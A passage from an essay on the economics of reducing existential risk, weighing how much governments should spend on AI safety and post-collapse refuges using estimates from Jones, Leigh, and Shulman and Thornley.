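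The economist Jones (2025) reaches much larger figures for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* He starts from the amounts people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, which imply that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations. He says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

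The first step of that calculation scales with the probability, so a twentyfold cut in the probability would lower $100,000 per person to $5,000, and 5% of GDP to 0.25%. That is still a large sum for a national government, but it would no longer justify reorganising an economy.

Neglect could keep returns high even after such a cut. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh explains that governments are likely to spend too little because a country that reduces the risk pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including people not yet born. Companies have strong reasons to build more capable technology and weaker ones to pay for safeguards that also protect their rivals. Shulman and Thornley add that when several developers could release a risky system, the one that most underestimates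 the danger is the most likely to release it. This selection effect increases the danger itself, and lowering a forecaster's estimate does not correct the developer's mistake.

A large downward correction to the risk estimates most weakens the case for measures that help only after civilisation has collapsed. Shulman and Thornley support refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild, but call them a "pure longtermist" good because people alive today would gain little from them. They think governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay. A refuge that would work after either a pandemic or a nuclear war is useful whichever threat ranks first, but it is still worth less if the total risk is lower.
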